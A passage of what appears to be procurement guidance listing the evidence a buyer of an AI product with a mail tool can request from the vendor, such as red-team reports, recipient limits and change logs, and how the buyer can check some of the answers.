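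- the code or configuration that limits who can receive mail, or an independent reviewer's report on it;
- a bill of materials for the packages, models and connected tools;
- every format the display accepts, every address it may contact, and confirmation that none of them forwards requests;
- the red-team report, with the number of attempts, the testers' knowledge of the defences, and how they detected a breach;
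- a log of changes to the model and system prompt, with advance notice of future ones;
- the vendor's own list of unresolved doubts.

The buyer can check some of the answers. The browser shows which addresses the page may contact, and a test account shows whether the mail tool rejects an outside recipient. If the vendor won't answer a question, the buyer should record it as an open doubt against the relevant sub-claim. If the doubt concerns who can receive mail, the buyer can switch off the mail tool until the vendor answers.
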